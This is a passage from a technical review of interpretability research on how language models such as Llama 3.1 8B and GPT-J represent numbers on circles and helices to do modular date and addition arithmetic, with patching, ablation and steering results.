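| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The figures for the first three tasks cover shifts of up to one cycle. Removing 28 neurons did far more damage than removing thousands of others, and the same 28 mattered in all four tasks.

The neurons fall into groups by period. Neurons in the period-5 group, for example, rise and fall every five steps as the total increases, and they write to the plane of the period-5 circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The group's contributions add up to a vector at roughly the matching angle, 144°. Two neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Zeroing only those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

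Each neuron in this block computes two values from its input and multiplies them, as the Clock formulas require. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value varies with the month, day or hour and the other with the shift. So Llama may well combine angles on circles, but these circles come from the decimal system rather than from the week or the year.

### Why replacing the weekday still worked

The successful weekday replacements are compatible with this account because they changed an earlier stage:

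| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Token | the weekday or month in the question | the last token of the prompt |
| Layers | early layers, before the day moves on at about layers 15 to 17 | layer 18 |
| Shape | a circle of days or months | circles of period 2, 5, 10 and longer |
| What it holds | the input | the total |

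Writing Thursday into the circle at the weekday token changes the input to the addition. Later layers copy the new day to the last token, and whatever procedure does the addition there starts from Thursday. The circle can therefore be part of the causal chain even if the model adds elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to separate a concept's geometry from the computation.

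The late steering results also fit, because Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, and by then the model again represents the answer on a circle of days.

These results don't rule out rotation everywhere. Nobody appears to have repeated the cross-task patches in Mistral 7B, which may add differently. In Llama, the researchers didn't study how the model turns 14 into February. The circle that appears at layers 22 to 25 might take part in that conversion, or it might only store the result. The researchers also tested only forward shifts, so the model might use another method for a question such as "What month is four months before July?"

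### Numbers on a helix

Decimal circles first attracted attention in work on ordinary arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They modelled the activation for a number a as a helix, with a straight line for size and four circles that share it:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

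The matrix C contains the contribution of each of these nine functions along each direction of the activation. Its entries come from a linear regression on the top 100 principal components.

The circles are useful because they can correct one another. On the circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a reading that could be off by 10° in either direction might only narrow the number to between about 12 and 18. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so the same error still leaves the last digit clear. If that digit is 4, the number must be 14. To test the alternative of adding along a line, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations. The fit had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along the line gave the right total less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

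"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with one number changed, then replacing the activation for that number with the one the helix predicts for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The top nine principal components raised it by 6.13 and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, so most of the effect came from the periodic part.

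The helix also passed several controls. It still outperformed the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. When the researchers left out every number ending in 3, those numbers still fell close to their correct positions, with 93 between 89 and 95. That test used only the circle of period 100, so it doesn't show that 3 falls between 2 and 4 on the circle of period 10.

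The helix doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number. It did better than the principal components on subtraction and on deciding whether a number is odd or even, but worse on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

### How far the Clock explanation goes

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models use the Clock algorithm to combine the two helices. As evidence, they show that at some layers of GPT-J, a nine-parameter helix for the total predicts the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components do. They could not isolate the multiplication that the Clock formulas require. The fit for the total was weaker in Llama, and they think Llama may also add in other ways because its MLP neurons work differently. The multiplying neurons at layer 18 provide some of the missing evidence for multiplication, although they don't prove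 that Llama follows the formulas exactly.

Nikankin and colleagues give a competing account in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb held by separate neurons. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 2 or 7 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but it helps to set an angle when combined with neurons that respond at other points of the same five-step cycle.

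Periodic structure alone is weak evidence that a model computes with the shape. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that Fourier structure in number representations is universal across language models, but that a geometry in which the numbers are linearly separable appears only with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimisers. The results of a frequency analysis can also depend on exactly how many numbers are analysed. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a period-2 component when they analysed 360 numbers, but not when they analysed 361.

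Todd and colleagues' results both support and complicate the idea that the model computes with the shape. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on months questions with totals of up to 96, and it answered 36.3% correctly. They then trained a small add-on to make the circles for the month and the shift more regular at layer 18, using periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The add-on was not trained on the answers, but accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the best result from training on the correct months (71.9%). Shaping randomly chosen planes in the same way lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and assigning numbers to the wrong positions on the real circles lowered it to 10.2%. Training on the correct months also sharpened the decimal circles for the total but changed little at other periods.

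But when the researchers copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that had changed most. The training therefore helped largely through changes outside the planes it targeted, as in the line-breaking task. This result and the high steering strength both suggest that the probes' planes hold only part of what later layers read.

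Their results also complicate the idea that Llama's errors arise mainly when it converts a total to a month. If they did, training an add-on after layer 18 should help. But training one on the correct answers helped at layers up to about 14 and made little difference later. Both findings could still be right, because an early add-on might produce a total that the existing conversion handles better.

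### Choosing patches that separate the hypotheses

Testing whether the model computes with a circular group of features requires a second task that uses the same proposed variable. If the group at the last token holds a total, copying it into an addition prompt should produce that number, whereas if it holds a month, copying it into a question about seasons should produce the right season. Running both patches at each layer from 18 to 25 could show where the total becomes a month. The seasons question is needed because the output of an addition prompt is unlikely to show that the group holds a month.

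The values matter as much as the task, because rotation and ordinary addition predict different results for months only when the total is above twelve. A patch from "six months after August" can separate the two hypotheses, since rotation predicts something equivalent to 2 and ordinary addition predicts 14. Both predict 2 for "one month after January", so a patch from that prompt can't separate them. Weekday questions need totals above seven for the same reason.

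A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one because the model might represent the same variable in different directions for the two tasks, or number its values differently, as with the unexplained shift of four for weekdays. The researcher can detect a constant shift by looking at the whole pattern of outputs before fixing the expected answers, but should then confirm the new numbering on prompts that weren't used to choose it.
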